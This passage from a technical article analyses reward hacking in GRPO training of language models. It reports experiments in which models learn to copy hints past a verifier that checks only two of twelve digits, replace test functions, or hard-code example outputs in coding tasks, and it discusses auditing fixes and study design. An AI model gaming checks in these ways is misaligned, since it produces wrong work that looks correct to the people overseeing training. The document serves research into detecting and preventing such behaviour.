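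Dropping an exploit stops training from reinforcing it directly but does not make it less likely. Training can still strengthen the same behaviour through other answers or other problems, because they update the same model parameters. Zero-variance filtering is much weaker than this experiment's filter because it removes only groups that already had no reward gradient.

### A verifier that checks two digits of twelve

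Moya and colleagues tested their theory on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, for a total of only 320 answers. The table gives averages over five runs for each of two starting mixtures.

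| Starting mixture (correct / copied / rejected) | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% |

With the first mixture, acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs, so training would have looked nearly perfect to anyone watching only the reward. The simplest version of the theory predicts this outcome, because exploits started as more than half of accepted answers (56% and 61%).

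These runs had no reference penalty and made at most one update on each new batch, so clipping could not slow the exploit. The model had already practised the exploit, so the experiment is a good test of how training amplifies a known exploit but a poor guide to how quickly a model would discover one.

Groups with identical rewards were rare at first and must have become common. If every prompt had the average acceptance rate, about 5% of groups of eight would have identical rewards at 69.5% acceptance, and about 95% would at 99.4%. By the end, about nine rounds in ten would have produced no update from the reward, which largely freezes training with the exploit in place.

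Dynamic sampling would have kept the updates going by generating about 21 groups to find each mixed one, but those updates would probably have made exploits even more common. Almost all accepted answers were exploits by then, so a typical mixed group would have contained seven exploits and one rejected answer.

Moya and colleagues reversed the trend by auditing accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct each update. Final accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, which took an average of only 72 audits per run. The correction could update the model even when every answer in the batch had passed the verifier and GRPO itself made no update. A simpler correction, which subtracted the estimated gradient of the exploits directly, did about as well by the end but raised correctness more slowly.

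### Loopholes that work on every prompt

The multiplication experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* showed that a wrong answer spreads more easily when the verifier accepts it on many prompts. The results described earlier used exact gradients, but Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they repeated the experiment with ordinary GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem.

The share of exploits among rewarded answers fell by 10 percentage points when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one of the 64 problems, and rose by 66 points when one wrong answer worked on all of them. The share rose instead of falling once a wrong answer worked on more than about 27% of problems. With plain gradient descent, this threshold was about 7%, and an exploit that worked on every problem eventually replaced all correct answers.

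The number of errors in the verifier mattered less than how widely each one could be exploited. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues varied both by a factor of eight. How widely an error could be exploited explained 43% of the variation in the balance between exploits and correct answers, while the verifier's overall error rate explained 12%.

The result also depends on the starting model. In the first experiments, the model had learned each wrong answer mainly on the problems where the verifier accepted it. Li and colleagues then gave every run the same starting model, which produced a particular wrong answer about equally often on all problems, and changed only where the verifier accepted it. Training now suppressed the wrong answer even when it was accepted on half of the problems, because the model kept producing it on the other half, where it received no reward. The wrong answer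 avoided suppression only when the verifier accepted it on every problem.

Replacing the test function in the coding task works on every problem, which may be why this exploit spread so reliably in the runs by Wong and colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that, with the second loophole, hard-coding came to dominate even though few early answers were clear cases of it and many were ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass the example tests. This may also be because copying the example outputs works on every problem, whereas a particular bug helps on only one.

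If that explanation is right, initial frequency is a poor predictor of which exploit will spread. Under the same explanation, clipping might still help somewhat, since the exploit that spread was initially rare and the upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. The multiplication runs can't show whether it does because they used no clipping, and the clipping settings of the coding runs are unknown.

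### Rewarding lucky guesses

A correct answer can also earn its reward by luck. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's large advantages for rare successes teach models to guess, and they propose a replacement called SignBalance. It gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and scales the wrong answers so that each group's advantages add up to zero:

advantage of a correct answer = 1

advantage of a wrong answer = −(number correct / number wrong)

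For a group of sixteen, the two methods compare as follows. The last two columns give the group coefficient.

| Correct answers | GRPO (correct / wrong) | SignBalance (correct / wrong) | GRPO group | SignBalance group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +1 / −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +1 / −15 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

SignBalance reduces the influence of a lone success, whether it comes from insight, luck or an exploit, partly by moving weight from hard prompts to ones the model nearly always solves. The size of the advantage is independent of the number of correct answers only for answers that are themselves correct, although Wang and colleagues describe it without that restriction. A lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −15, almost four times its size under GRPO.

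SignBalance's published procedure gives +1 to every answer in a group that is entirely correct, so these groups produce a gradient unless the implementation handles them separately. If a model exploits the verifier in all sixteen answers, SignBalance would keep reinforcing the exploit, whereas GRPO would stop.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had answers that are easy to guess, as in multiple-choice questions, and the other four did not.

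| Method | Guessable answers | Open answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| GRPO | 38.5% | 30.0% | 34.2% |
| DAPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
| SignBalance | 43.1% | 30.1% | 36.6% |

SignBalance's gain over GRPO is almost entirely on guessable answers, as the theory predicts. But DAPO gained nearly as much on these answers, and in its original form it uses GRPO's formula for advantages. Something other than the size of the advantages can therefore produce a similar improvement. Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling are candidates, but Wang and colleagues say that only the advantage calculation differed between methods, so it is unclear which parts of DAPO they used. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DAPO scored 42.6%, GRPO 42.8% and SignBalance 43.8%.

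Some of these differences are also very small in absolute terms. The scores on the SAT mathematics test are all multiples of 1/64, so SignBalance's six-point gain over GRPO probably amounts to four answers. For each method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

Another problem with the explanation is that the model practised on problems that mostly require a written answer, where guesses are rarely right. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also say that guessing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but that figure is the share of problems whose answer is on the list. A random guess from the list would be right about a tenth as often, or 2.1% of the time. It is hard to see how training could teach much guessing at those rates.

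SignBalance may well be useful, but the experiment provides little evidence about reward hacking because it measured accuracy and did not count guesses during training. A better test would train on multiple-choice questions and check whether the model's reasoning supports the option it selects.

### When clipping stops working in image models

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) links clipping to over-optimisation more directly, in GRPO training of models that generate images by removing noise step by step. The probability ratios tended to fall below 1, and their spread changed from step to step. The ratios of reinforced samples therefore rarely reached the upper limit, so clipping failed to restrain those samples. The reward kept rising while image quality and the match between picture and prompt got worse.

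The proposed fix normalises the ratios so that clipping can act on reinforced samples again, and it reduced the damage. It also rebalances the gradients from different steps, so the improvement may not come from clipping alone. The fault in the ratios is specific to this kind of model, but the result shows that a working upper limit can slow over-optimisation of a flawed reward.

The nearest comparison in language models is the experiment by Çağatan and colleagues, in which the model trained with clipping exploited a learned reward more than the model trained with a quadratic penalty. Neither result shows how the width of the clipping range affects the discovery of an exploit in a coding task.

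### How large an effect would be visible?

Reward hacking begins at very different times in runs of the same recipe, so a direct test requires many runs. Deng and colleagues ran each of their eight main recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets of hacking differed by 23.5% on average.

In the idealised calculation for an exploit that depends on one rare token, raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 made hacking begin nine steps earlier. If hacking normally begins around step 100, the random difference between two groups of five runs would be more than twice that nine-step effect. Reducing this noise to half the effect would take roughly 140 runs per setting. At about 13 GPU-hours per run of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the comparison would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, less than half of what Deng and colleagues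 used for their full set of runs.

Detecting a difference as large as the 70 steps between easy and hard problems would take far fewer runs. Dynamic sampling could plausibly have an effect that large late in training, when most problems have become easy and the filter discards most groups.

The test would need several updates per batch, because otherwise clipping would have no effect. It would also need to count exploits among all generated answers, including those in discarded groups. A count based only on the training batch would miss the prompts for which every answer exploits the reward.
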